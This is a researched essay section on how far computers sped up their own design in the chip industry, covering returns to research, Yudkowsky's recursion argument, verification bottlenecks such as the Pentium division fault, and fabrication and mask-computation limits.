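Moore's law stayed steady partly because the industry kept spending more to maintain it. Bloom and colleagues collected the research budgets of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of manufacturing equipment. They divided this spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers it could pay for. By 2014 that number was 18 times as high as in 1971, an average rise of 6.8% a year. The version of their paper published in 2020 has the same 18-fold figure.

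Transistor counts were growing at the same rate as before, so each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate. The number depends on whose research is counted. A narrow measure, which weights each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, gives an 8-fold rise in effort, and a broader one gives a 26-fold rise. For Intel alone the rise is 347-fold, but Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

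Dividing the growth rate of performance by that of effort gives an estimate of r, the returns to research:

r = 35% / 7% = 5

Counting doublings gives a similar answer. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times, while research effort doubled about four times. The narrow measure of effort raises r to about 7, and the broad one lowers it to about 4.6.

An r of 5 is very high compared with the r of about 0.3 that the paper's figures imply for the whole American economy. Progress in chips became harder as chips improved, but much less so than in most other fields. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because strong demand for better chips led companies to expand their research so fast.

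In the growth model, an r above 1 is enough for acceleration if research effort grows along with performance. The returns to research were high enough for explosive growth, but effort didn't keep pace with performance because it came mainly from people and not from the chips. Research budgets rose by about 7% a year, which made performance rise by about five times that, and both rates stayed constant.

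The estimate divides one growth rate by the other, which assumes that research effort caused the progress. Erdil and colleagues criticize the paper's estimate for the whole economy for this reason, because the data don't show that adding researchers was an important cause of growth. The same objection applies to chips. Bloom and colleagues also assumed a constant 35% growth rate for the whole period, so their figures can't show whether progress sped up when companies spent more.

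Much of the effort also went into manufacturing rather than design. Transistor counts rise mainly because factories learn to make smaller transistors, and the calculation includes the research budgets of equipment makers. Each of these ITRS editions complained that investment in manufacturing technology dominated investment in design technology. According to Kahng and colleagues, the design-tool industry's revenue stayed at just over 2% of chip sales for two decades. An r of 5 therefore mostly describes the returns from making transistors smaller rather than from improving design software.

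Transistor counts also overstate progress. ITRS contributors mention a saying in consumer electronics that the number of transistors grows exponentially while their value to the user grows only linearly. The returns to research would be lower if progress were measured by value to the user.

### Using computers or running on them

The strength of the loop depends on how much designers benefited from having faster computers when they designed the next ones. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) that they benefited very little. He was responding to the claim that Moore's law was already recursive because chip engineers used computers.

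He compared the engineers to someone who buys a single $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The bond raises the owner's income from $100,000 to $100,500, where it stays. Wealth grows exponentially only if the owner keeps reinvesting the interest, so that each gain adds to later gains. Even then, growth is slow if the owner reinvests only a tiny share.

To find out which kind of loop Intel had, Yudkowsky asked what would happen to its progress if its engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, or if they received sealed computers from 2018 that they couldn't copy. He guessed that neither change would affect Moore's law much, with a doubling in perhaps nineteen or seventeen months instead of eighteen. He thought Intel's research depended much more on salaries and factories than on computing power, though he said he was open to correction from anyone who worked there.

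Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed. If each doubling of chip speed takes 18 months of their thinking time, the first takes 18 calendar months. The engineers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that four and a half, and so on. These times add up to 36 months, at which point chip speed in the model becomes infinite. Yudkowsky meant this as an illustration, not a forecast. He noted that physical limits would intervene, and he assumed that the engineers would also have faster robots, sensors and factories.

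The same scenario is gentler if we account for the 18-fold rise in research effort. If the number of these engineers stays fixed and progress gets harder at the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated, with β at 0.2 and λ at 1, each doubling takes about 57% as long as the last, instead of half as long. Growth still accelerates sharply. The important difference from the real Intel is that faster chips in this scenario speed up the whole research staff, not just the simulations they run.

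### Simulations that grow with the chips

A former Intel engineer, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay as Jed, thought that Yudkowsky had underestimated the importance of computing power, and that the pace of progress was probably close to proportional to it. Engineers need physically realistic simulations to find a chip's slowest signal paths and test their repairs, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. Jed also described a colleague who wrote software to watch a working chip through an electron microscope, and used it to find manufacturing faults that no one had been able to diagnose. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't known how heavily Intel relied on simulating the physics.

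When Yudkowsky asked for numbers, Jed estimated that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel complete a design cycle hundreds of times faster, if nothing else changed. But he conservatively assumed that they wouldn't speed up the development of manufacturing processes, which requires many physical experiments. Since the manufacturing process limits how many transistors fit on a chip, the extra computing power wouldn't directly produce denser chips. Intel would more likely use it to try radical designs. So even on Jed's account, faster computers might have contributed little to Moore's law in its original sense, while greatly improving what engineers could build with the transistors they had.

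Jed also explained why decades of faster computers had not already produced this speed-up. Chips had become hundreds of times more complex, and the larger simulations needed to design them used up the gains in computer speed, so design cycles had stayed about the same length.

Suppose, for example, that simulating a new chip takes three months, and that both the computation it needs and the speed of computers double every two years. Simulating each later chip then also takes three months. With computers that are 64 times faster, equivalent to six doublings, the same simulation would take less than a day and a half. If the engineers keep those machines while the computation needed continues to double, the simulation will take three months again after 12 years. If they instead receive new machines that are always six doublings ahead, it will stay at less than a day and a half. In both cases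 the engineers work faster than before, but they don't keep getting faster.

According to Jed, taking computers away would have had a much larger effect than Yudkowsky guessed. With hundreds of times less computing power, Intel would have had to introduce new designs much more slowly and avoid anything that risked a timing fault. Jed's claim is compatible with weak acceleration, because engineers can depend completely on a tool that only just keeps up with the growth of their task.

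Other commenters doubted that computing power was the main limit. The speed of single processors had stopped rising by 2008, and Jed had said that Intel couldn't easily substitute large clusters because software for them was hard to write. When Yudkowsky asked whether this would slow Moore's law, Jed answered that programmers had by then learned to get almost proportional gains from dozens of processors, and sometimes from hundreds. One commenter, still unconvinced, argued that Moore's law should now either break down or speed up, unless software for many processors happened to improve at exactly the right rate. Another thought that Yudkowsky was looking for the loop in the wrong place, because Intel's chips also help the people who make its software, screens and other equipment.

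The economist Robin Hanson objected to the word "recursive" itself. A set of activities can each help the next one grow, in a circle, without growth accelerating. Moore's law may be such a case, and the growth model shows how. Suppose that computing power accounts for 20% of research effort and people account for 80%, with computing power growing by 35% a year and the number of people by 7%. Total effort then grows by 12.6% a year:

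0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 35% = 12.6%

Bloom and colleagues' method misses most of this, because it counts a dollar spent on computers as the same amount of researchers' work however powerful the computers become. With effort growing at 12.6%, r is about 2.8 instead of 5. Because computing power is a fifth of the effort, growth would accelerate only if r were above 5.

The feedback still matters a great deal in this example. If the researchers' computers had never improved, effort would have grown by only 5.6% a year and performance by about 16%, instead of 35%. Nobody in the 2008 exchange had measured the true share, and a steady growth rate is compatible with either a large or a tiny share. Design automation may have made computers improve much faster than they otherwise would have, without making the rate of improvement rise over time.

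## Did verification and human review become the bottleneck?

Verification grew to take up about half the time of a typical chip project, and probably most of its engineers' work. This limited how much a project could gain from faster design tools. But computers took over much of the checking, and between 2014 and 2020 companies verified larger chips without spending a growing share of each project on verification. Automation did least to reduce the work left to people, such as deciding what a chip should do and tracing failures to their causes.

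### Why checking grows faster than designing

Suppose an engineer has written the RTL for a unit that adds two 32-bit numbers. There are 2^64 possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The engineer may only have to change one number in the code to widen the unit to 64 bits, but testing all 2^128 input pairs at the same speed would take about 10^22 years.

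Software can prove an adder correct without trying every pair of numbers, because an adder is regular enough. Most of a processor is less regular, and its behavior also depends on what it did before. Each extra one-bit register doubles the number of states a circuit could be in.

Combining blocks adds more cases to check, because any two blocks might not work together. Ten blocks form 45 pairs and 20 blocks form 190, so doubling the number of blocks roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An engineer can license ten more blocks far faster than design them, but the team still has to check how they behave alongside everything else on the chip.

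### What each method can establish

Verification usually starts with simulation. Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues at Intel describe the company's routine in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (2009). Engineers begin with easy inputs to see whether the design works at all, then try difficult cases, and finally run large numbers of random inputs. They simulate each major part of the processor separately, which is faster and easier to control, and also simulate the whole chip to check whether the parts work together.

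A failed test means there is a mistake in the design or in the test, while a pass shows only that the design worked for that input. Simulation is too slow to try many inputs on a whole chip. Intel's simulation of the complete Core i7 ran at two or three clock cycles a second, while the finished processor ran at 2.66 billion. A single simulation would have needed roughly 30 to 40 years to reproduce one second of the chip's work. Kaivola and colleagues estimate that all the simulation on a large server farm before manufacture added up to no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

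Engineers use coverage measures to see what their random tests have reached. For a queue that holds eight requests, they might list four situations: the queue is empty, it is full, a request arrives as another leaves, and a request arrives when there is no room. If the tests never fill the queue, the coverage report shows a gap, and an engineer can make the random requests arrive faster. Full coverage means the tests reached everything on the list. The list may still be incomplete, and a test can reach a situation without checking the right output. Intel's engineers hoped that random tests aimed at the listed situations would also hit some nobody had thought of. They found that the last few items on a list could be extremely hard to reach.

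Emulation speeds up testing by configuring a large, special-purpose machine to act as the new chip, so that many gates work at once instead of one program calculating them in turn. Engineers can then start an operating system on a chip that hasn't been built yet. Semiconductor Engineering's *Beyond The Water Cooler* explains that simulators had relied on faster processors for much of their improvement. When clock speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, simulation fell behind the growth of chips, and emulation became essential for the largest designs. Faster general-purpose computers were no longer enough to check their successors, so companies had to buy machines made for the purpose. An emulator can run far more tests than a simulator, but it still only checks the cases that someone runs.

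Model checking can cover every case. Suppose a circuit shares a connection between two requesters and has one register for each, set to 1 when that requester has access. The circuit starts at 00 and, depending on the requests, can stay there or move to 01 or 10. The model checker lists these states and works out which states can follow each one. If it finds only the same three, no others can be reached, so it has proved that the circuit never reaches 11, where both requesters have access, whatever the requests and however long it runs.

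Checking every state is difficult because each one-bit register doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with 300 such registers has about 2 × 10^90 possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Model checkers use formulas to represent huge sets of states without listing them, but these formulas can also become too large. Engineers then split up the problem or check only a limited number of clock cycles, though a limited check proves nothing about later cycles. Even a complete proof can miss a requirement that nobody wrote down. For example, a circuit that never grants access would pass the test above.

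Equivalence checking compares two versions of a design, usually the RTL and the gates made from it. The software pairs up the registers in the two versions. For each pair, it builds a formula that is true whenever the logic feeding the two registers gives different results, then tries to prove that the formula can never be true. This lets companies trust a synthesis program that rewrites millions of gates without anyone reading the result. But if an engineer's RTL adds 2 where it should add 1, the gates will do the same and the check will pass.

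### The Pentium division fault

Intel released its Pentium processor in 1993 with a fault that the company's checks had missed. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), by Ken Shirriff, traces the fault to the division circuit. The earlier 486 worked out one bit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium divided twice as fast because it worked out two bits at a time, using a table to choose each digit.

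The method allows negative digits, so it can tolerate digits that are slightly wrong. To divide 870 by 30, a person might guess 3 for the tens digit. That is too high, because 30 × 30 is 900, leaving a remainder of −30. The method then uses −1 as the next digit instead of starting again, and 3 tens minus 1 gives the right answer, 29. Since a digit only has to be close, the Pentium could look it up using the first few bits of the divisor and of the remainder. Its table had 2,048 entries, and its digits ranged from −2 to 2. Five entries contained 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct.

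The circuit used those entries only in rare circumstances. Intel's own testing uncovered the fault in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and about one value in 9 billion triggered it. If a fault affects a share p of all inputs, the chance that N random tests will find it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

A billion random divisions would therefore have had only about a 10% chance of exposing the fault. Raising the chance to 95% would have taken about 27 billion. Handwritten tests could easily have missed the fault too, because an engineer who believes a circuit can never use a table entry has no reason to test that entry.

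Intel said an error in a script had left five entries out of the table. Shirriff read the pattern of transistors on the chip, found 16 missing entries (11 of them harmless), and concluded that someone had made a mathematical mistake in defining the table. If a script dropped entries from a correct table, comparing the chip with that table would have revealed the error. But if the table was wrong from the start, the chip would have matched it, and only a check against the mathematics of division would have revealed the mistake.

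Intel's engineers considered the problem trivial and corrected it in new chips without announcing it. That October Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. Intel's support staff brushed him off, so he emailed magazines and others who might be interested. The story spread through online forums to newspapers and television. Users were angry that Intel would replace chips only for those who could convince an engineer that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel offered everyone a replacement. The fault and its aftermath cost Intel $475 million. Testing had found the fault about five months before Nicely did, so much of the damage came from people's decisions about how serious it was and who deserved a new chip.

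### Proof instead of testing

The fault gave Intel a strong reason to invest in mathematical proof. Two of its engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), write that formal verification of arithmetic circuits has been a focus there ever since. A research project first proved the arithmetic of the Pentium Pro, and the product team later did the proofs for the Pentium 4 itself. According to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021), formal verification of the circuits that carry out instructions had by then been standard in virtually all of Intel's Core processor projects for two decades.

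The main technique is symbolic simulation. Ordinary simulation puts a 0 or a 1 on each input, whereas symbolic simulation can use a variable that stands for either. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, its output is the formula "a AND b", which covers all four cases in one run. For a circuit that takes two 80-bit numbers, a single run can in principle cover all 2^160 input pairs. The method works well when data flows straight through a circuit. It works less well on control logic, where results feed back into earlier steps and an engineer has to supply an invariant, a statement that is true when the circuit starts and stays true after every clock cycle.

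For the Core i7, Intel relied mainly on proof to verify the execution cluster, the part of each processor core that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of basic instruction. The team used ordinary simulation early on but dropped the long campaign of random tests it would normally have run to reach its coverage goals. Three faults in the cluster reached the first chips, fewer than in any other major part of the design.

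One of the three escaped because the team's specification was incomplete, and another because nobody had yet done the proof for that piece of logic. The third escaped because the agreed rules for working with the memory circuits were wrong, although the cluster followed them correctly. Simulation of the whole chip also caught two faults that the proofs had missed.

The project took about 20 person-years. At the ITRS's estimate of $457,000 a year for a designer and tools, that is about $9 million, or 2% of what the Pentium fault cost. Kaivola and colleagues report that the proofs needed only a fraction of the computing that Intel's usual simulations would have used. In this case the better method also found more faults, but it didn't save people's time, because the team was about as large as one that relied on testing, or slightly larger.

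### What the industry surveys found

Siemens EDA, which sells verification software, commissions a survey of chip engineers from the Wilson Research Group every two years. The survey is the longest record of how much effort verification takes, but Siemens benefits if companies think verification is getting harder. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) explains that Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers, while Wilson ran the survey. Siemens kept its own customer list out of the sample to reduce bias.

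The latest edition, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study*, came out in September 2026 and had 604 participants. Of these, 320 worked on chips with fixed circuits and 284 on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits engineers can change after manufacture. On fixed chips, verification took an average of 49% of project time, and only 5% of participants reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version back from the factory could go into production.

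The table compares this edition with earlier ones. Most of the figures up to 2020 come from *2020 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* (Foster, 2020), a presentation by Siemens' chief verification scientist. The success rates for those years come from Siemens' *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. For 2022, the sample size comes from SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, and the results come from *Part 12* of Siemens' series on that edition. The 2024 results come from Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. The participant counts include people who worked on FPGAs, but the other columns cover only fixed chips.

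| Edition | Participants | Project time spent on verification | First-silicon success | Projects behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 1,886 | 57% | 30–33% | not given |
| 2016 | 1,738 | 54% | 30–33% | 69% |
| 2018 | 1,205 | 53% | 26% | not given |
| 2020 | 1,492 | 56% | 30–33% | 68% |
| 2022 | 980 | not given | 24% | 66% |
| 2024 | 597 | not given | 14% | 75% |
| 2026 | 604 | 49% | 5% | "most" |

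Part of the fall in first-silicon success may reflect a change in who answered the survey. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that the company recruited from industry lists until 2022 and from 2024 used a firm that supplies survey participants, although its report on the 2024 edition still described a sample drawn from industry lists. The newer samples seem to include more people responsible for whole systems. The drop from 24% to 14% is therefore hard to interpret. The later drop from 14% to 5% is better evidence because Siemens recruited people in the same way both times, although 5% of 320 participants is only 16 people. Also, many of the 2026 participants worked on processors and AI chips, which are among the hardest to verify.

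Some respins are planned, so a respin doesn't always mean that verification failed. Intel said it aimed for the first manufactured version of a processor to work well enough for further testing, and it usually planned another nine to twelve months of work after that. A Synopsys executive told Semiconductor Engineering that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins. A company that plans for a second version won't report first-silicon success even if everything goes as expected.

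Mistakes in the logic were the most common cause of respins in 2022, as in earlier editions. Siemens traced these mistakes mostly to design errors, but also to specifications that were wrong, incomplete or changed during the project. Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals, were another major cause. They contributed to respins on nearly half of the chips with fewer than a million gates, so large size was not the only cause. Participants in 2026 also reported problems with firmware, power, timing, safety and security. Foster cautions in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that the results don't show that any single factor caused the decline.

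### How much could faster design help?

Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of what these shares mean for a project. If verification takes 49% of the time and software makes all the other work ten times faster, the speedup for the whole project is:

1 / (0.49 + 0.51/10) ≈ 1.8

Verification and the other work each take close to half of the project's time, so an equally large improvement in either would help about as much. Even eliminating one of them would make the project only about twice as fast.

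The calculation treats verification as starting after design ends. In practice the two overlap, and at Intel they start at the same time. Faster design could therefore save even less time than calculated if verification already determines the finishing date, or more if verification engineers spend much of their time waiting for designers. The time spent on verification also varies widely around the survey's averages. Projects that mostly combine verified blocks from earlier chips spend little time on it, while projects with a lot of new circuitry spend much more.

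### Machine time and human time

People in the industry often say that verification takes 70% of a project's effort. Foster (2013) declined to confirm this even after reviewing his own survey data, and wrote that it was hard to put any number on the effort. Staff numbers from the 2020 edition allow a rough estimate. At its busiest, the average project had 11.4 verification engineers and 10.3 design engineers, and the designers spent 47% of their time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, the share of the engineers' work that went into verification was:

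(11.4 + 0.47 × 10.3) / (11.4 + 10.3) ≈ 75%

This estimate compares peak headcounts, not total hours, so it could be well off. It suggests that verification takes a larger share of engineers' work than of project time. The imbalance can be much greater on processors, where five verification engineers for every designer is not unusual, according to Siemens' *Part 8*, another article on the 2022 edition.

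Computers now do nearly all of the repetitive checking, and verification engineers spend most of their time on related tasks. In the 2020 edition, they spent 41% of their time debugging, 24% creating tests and running simulations, 19% building the software that surrounds the design during a test, and 13% planning.

Debugging takes so long because a failed test may reveal little about its cause. A wrong value can sit in a register for thousands of clock cycles before it affects an output. The engineer has to trace it back through the circuit, then decide whether the fault lies in the design, the test, the reference model or the specification. Siemens points out that debugging time varies greatly between projects, which makes schedules hard to plan. Automation makes it easier to search a record of the signals, but it lets a team run many more tests, and each new kind of failure needs an explanation.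 Debugging is now one of the main uses of AI in verification. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in 2026 used AI for verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9% had integrated it broadly.

The work of deciding what to test has changed more than it has shrunk. Random tests save engineers from writing every input, but engineers still have to decide which situations matter. Ashish Darbari, head of the verification company Axiomise, told Semiconductor Engineering that his staff often find faults in how a design handles errors within two or three weeks of joining a project. He blamed designers' lack of time, and thought that too few people asked what happens at the limits of normal operation. Darbari has a commercial interest in this view because his company is paid to solve the problem, but the Pentium's missing table entries fit the pattern he described.

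Formal methods add to the work of writing specifications. A person can guess what a vague specification means, but a proof requires an exact statement of what the circuit should do and what it can assume about its surroundings. Intel's Core i7 team automatically turned its assumptions into checks that ran during simulation of the full chip, and many of the assumptions needed correction. The extra work is worthwhile when a team can reuse the statements on later chips, as Intel did.

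Checking software also reports violations that turn out to be harmless, such as a signal path that is too slow but never used by the chip. An engineer has to examine each violation and either change the design or grant an exception, called a waiver. Granting too many waivers can hide a real fault, but fixing every harmless violation wastes time. The survey's breakdown of engineers' time has no separate category for this work, so it can't show whether better tools have reduced it.

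### Did verification keep up?

There is a good case that verification was never a bottleneck in the sense of holding back the industry. It took 57% of project time in 2014 and 56% in 2020, even though chips grew larger. Suppose a project starts with 50 days of design and 50 of verification, and the next chip is ten times as large. If designers become ten times as productive and verification doesn't improve, design still takes 50 days but verification takes 500, or 91% of the total. Since verification's actual share stayed close to half, it must have become more productive at roughly the same rate as design.

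Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* supports this reading, even though its sponsor sells tools to fix verification problems. It describes roughly twenty years in which designs grew, methods improved and first-silicon success stayed fairly stable. Moore's law also continued through most of that period.

Companies achieved some of this by hiring. The average number of verification engineers on a project rose from 4.8 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2014, while the number of designers rose only from 7.8 to 10.1. The number of verification engineers then barely grew, reaching 11.4 in 2020, so hiring can't explain how companies coped in those later years. Reuse of verified blocks, emulation and formal methods are more likely explanations, though the survey doesn't measure how much each contributed.

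Results in those years were stable but not good, with about two thirds of projects running late and about two thirds or more needing at least one respin. Companies might have released chips sooner or built more ambitious ones if checking had been easier. Verification probably made each generation slower and more expensive to develop, without making the delay grow from one generation to the next.

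That balance may now have ended. Foster told Semiconductor Engineering that the current approach was "not working", and compared the situation to the productivity gap of the 1990s. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg* argues that there are too few leading-edge chips to account for the decline in 2024. Matt Graham of Cadence, another maker of design tools, explained the decline differently, saying that some companies that used to produce one chip every 18 months now want four or five a year and haven't hired enough people to match.

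If engineers' time is scarcer than money, a company may reasonably send a chip to the factory earlier and use the first version to find the remaining faults. A real chip runs about a billion times faster than Intel's full-chip simulation did. But each new version requires another set of masks and months of waiting.

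## How far did fabrication set the pace?

Fabrication held back the computer industry as a whole more than it held back most individual chip projects. A team usually spent longer on design and verification than it spent waiting for the factory. But the number of transistors it could put on a chip depended on a manufacturing process that took years to develop, and the number of chips it could sell depended on factories that took years to build.

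### A batch, a factory and a new process

A factory builds chips in layers on a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many copies of the same chip. For each layer, a machine uses a patterned plate called a mask to project an image onto a light-sensitive coating. Other machines then add or etch away material, following the pattern. According to the trade site EMSNow, the whole process has up to 1,400 steps and takes about 12 weeks on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. If 1,400 steps take 20 weeks, each takes an average of 2.4 hours, including the wait between machines. Final assembly and testing can add four to eight weeks, according to ECIA, a trade association.

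More machines let a factory handle more wafers at once, but every wafer still has to go through all the steps in order. The wait has also grown. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about three months on the 5-nanometre process of TSMC, the world's leading manufacturer of other companies' chips, and much longer on the 3-nanometre process. (These names identify generations of manufacturing and no longer match any measurement on the chip.)

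A new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by April 2026, but didn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027.

The consulting firm IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre factory that can process 50,000 wafers a month costs $28 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. Much of the money goes on machines that print the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet light. SemiAnalysis estimated that ten of these machines, at $150 million each, could process only about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month. At that rate, processing 50,000 wafers a month would take about 33 machines, costing $5 billion in total.

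Developing a new process takes longest. Wei said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop one, build the capacity and increase production. TSMC plans to start volume production on its next major process, A14, in 2028. It expects A14 chips to run 10–15% faster than 2-nanometre chips at the same power and to fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area.

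A long development time doesn't by itself make progress slow, because a company can start developing the next process before it finishes the current one. The rate of progress depends on how often new processes arrive and how much better each one is. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* describes a slowdown at TSMC, where the gap between new processes grew from 18–24 months to about two and a half years, and then to three.

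### One project or the whole industry

The 2001 edition of the ITRS argued that fabrication was not the main delay, because manufacturing took weeks, with little uncertainty, while design and verification took months or years, with a lot of uncertainty. This argument comes from the chapter on design, whose contributors had reason to stress design problems, but simple arithmetic supports it.

Suppose a project needs 24 months of design and verification and 4 months of fabrication. Fabrication is a seventh of the total, so halving it would save only two months. If software makes design and verification ten times faster, the whole project takes 6.4 months, which is 4.4 times faster, and fabrication accounts for more than 60% of that time. If the chip also needs a second 4-month fabrication run, the total falls from 32 months to 10.4, only about a threefold gain. Fabrication time mattered little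 to such a project in 2001, but it matters a great deal once design and verification get much faster. Long training runs might matter in the same way once other parts of AI research speed up.

Across the industry, factories limit how many chips companies can get. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) quotes Wei as saying "We are trying not to become the bottleneck", when customers wanted more chips than TSMC could make. *Foundryecosystem Report* (LaPedus) describes acute shortages of 3-nanometre capacity. TSMC raised its capital budget for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, compared with $101 billion over the previous three years combined. But its three new 3-nanometre factories were not due to start volume production until 2027 and 2028, and Wei expected supply to remain tight through 2027.

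The shortage came partly from the difficulty of predicting demand. If TSMC had known in 2023 how many AI chips its customers would want in 2026, it could have started building then, but it had good reason to be careful because an idle factory would be expensive. Construction time therefore limits how quickly output can respond to unexpected demand more than it limits growth over decades. TSMC can add some capacity sooner by converting machines from its 5-nanometre process to its 3-nanometre one.

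Slow construction matters more to the feedback loop. A new process now takes five to seven years to reach full production. Suppose better computers made process research instantaneous, but building a factory and increasing production still took three to five of those years. If the stages happen one after another, new processes would reach full production only about 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast. Companies could save more time by reusing existing factories, though they would still have to install machines and learn to make the new chips reliably.

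### Expensive mistakes

Each chip design needs its own set of masks. In 2001, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors put the cost of a set, together with the equipment that connects a wafer to a testing machine, at about $1 million. SemiAnalysis estimates that a set costs more than $10 million on a 7-nanometre process and about $40 million on a 3-nanometre one. The wafers for a first batch cost far less. IBS estimates that a 2-nanometre wafer costs $30,000, so 25 would cost $750,000.

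Masks are still a small part of the cost of developing a chip. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* cites an IBS estimate of $725 million to design a large 2-nanometre chip, for a company with no existing design blocks to reuse. A $40 million mask set is about 6% of that. In 2001, a $1 million set was about 7% of the cost of the ITRS's example chip.

A team that has to decide whether to spend another month checking its design can weigh the cost of that month against the cost of a respin. The extra month is worthwhile if:

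Δp × (M + T × D) > D

Here Δp is how much the extra checking reduces the chance of failure, M is the cost of new masks, T is the number of months a respin takes, and D is the cost of a month's delay, in salaries and lost sales.

Suppose masks cost $40 million, a respin takes four months, and each month of delay costs $5 million. A failure then costs $60 million. If another month of checking cuts the chance of failure from 40% to 25%, it saves $9 million on average and costs $5 million, so the team should keep checking. If masks cost $1 million instead, a failure costs only $21 million and the same month of checking saves about $3 million, so the team should manufacture the chip now.

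The answer also changes if the product is urgent. If masks cost $40 million but a month of delay costs $50 million, a failure costs $240 million. The extra month of checking then saves $36 million but costs $50 million. At these prices, the cost of the masks hardly matters, and a month of checking has to cut the chance of failure by more than about 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. Costly masks encourage a team to check more, but the urgency of getting to market can outweigh that, which helps explain why some large chipmakers plan for several respins.

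The example assumes that the second version always works and that the first is worthless. In practice, failure is less expensive than that, because engineers learn from a faulty chip and can sometimes repair the design by changing only a few masks. Sharing a production run also lowers the expense, as it did for the student projects of 1979.

Expensive trials also make designers more cautious. The ITRS recommended following strict design rules to prevent problems such as interference between wires, because this was cheaper than finding each problem later. It acknowledged that early methods of this kind sacrificed substantial density, speed and power efficiency. The cost of a failed batch can therefore make a chip worse even if the first batch works.

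### Computing the masks

Chipmakers also began using computers in fabrication. The features on an advanced chip are so small that light spreads and interferes as it passes from the mask to the wafer. Corners come out rounded, wires come out too short, and neighbouring shapes can merge. Computational lithography corrects for this by distorting the mask so that the blurred image has the intended shape.

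*Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI* (Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software works. It divides the edges of each shape into short segments and uses a model of the light and the coating to predict the printed outline. Then it measures how far each edge is from its intended position and calculates how to move the mask segments to compensate. It discards any move that would make the mask too hard to manufacture, and repeats the cycle with the new mask.

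For example, suppose the end of a wire prints 4 nanometres short, and each nanometre added to the wire's shape on the mask moves the printed edge by 2 nanometres. The software lengthens the shape by 2 nanometres. This also changes the light that reaches neighbouring wires, so the software has to predict the image again.

The work grows with each generation of chips. A modern layout contains trillions of shapes. From about the 22-nanometre generation, factories had to divide some layers between two, three or four masks, each needing its own corrections. Smaller features need finer grids and more accurate models, including the effect of the mask's thickness. Masks with curved shapes print better but typically take about ten times as much computing to design. NVIDIA (2024) put the work for a typical mask set at 30 million hours or more of processor time, or over 3,400 years on a single processor.

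Ordinary processors stopped improving fast enough to meet engineers' needs. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues cite figures showing that the speed of a single processing thread rose by more than 50% a year from 1986 to 2003, but by less than 4% a year from 2015 to 2017. Engineers therefore turned to graphics processors (GPUs), which carry out many calculations at once.

At first they used GPUs mainly to predict the image, which often took about half the running time. By Amdahl's law, even an instant prediction would only double the overall speed. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had to move the geometry onto GPUs too, which was harder because many of the calculations affect one another. For example, two mask edges might each have room to move into the gap between them, but end up too close if both move at once.

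In tests on 25 layouts with 1.6 billion shapes, the GPU software was on average 34 times as fast as software on ordinary processors. The researchers then trained an AI model to guess the corrected mask, so that the standard software could start from a better shape and finish in half as many rounds. This raised the speedup to 57 times, not counting the time to train the model. They calculated that 353 GPU systems could do the work of 40,690 conventional servers at less than a tenth of the power.

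The team used some of the extra speed to make better masks. They corrected the layouts for three focus settings instead of one, which reduced the speedup to 24 times. On real wafers, the range of focus over which the patterns printed properly grew by 35%, from 59 to 80 nanometres, and the average error in feature size fell by 19%. A wider range helps a factory produce more working chips. At the best focus, though, both sets of masks printed about equally well. The older software corrected for only one setting because three would have taken too much computing. NVIDIA, which sells GPUs, took part in the study.

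Processors contribute directly to the manufacture of their successors by helping to make the masks. Faster calculations can speed up the development of a new process, though they don't shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory. According to NVIDIA, engineers often have to recalculate the masks when they change the process, and waiting for the results had become a bottleneck.

Neither source measures how much time this saves over a whole development programme. NVIDIA announced in March 2024 that TSMC was moving the GPU software into production. With a lead time of five to seven years, TSMC would have started work on A14 between 2021 and 2023, before that announcement, so A14 can't show the full benefit. Wei still told analysts in 2026 that there were "no shortcuts".

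### What manufacturing contributed

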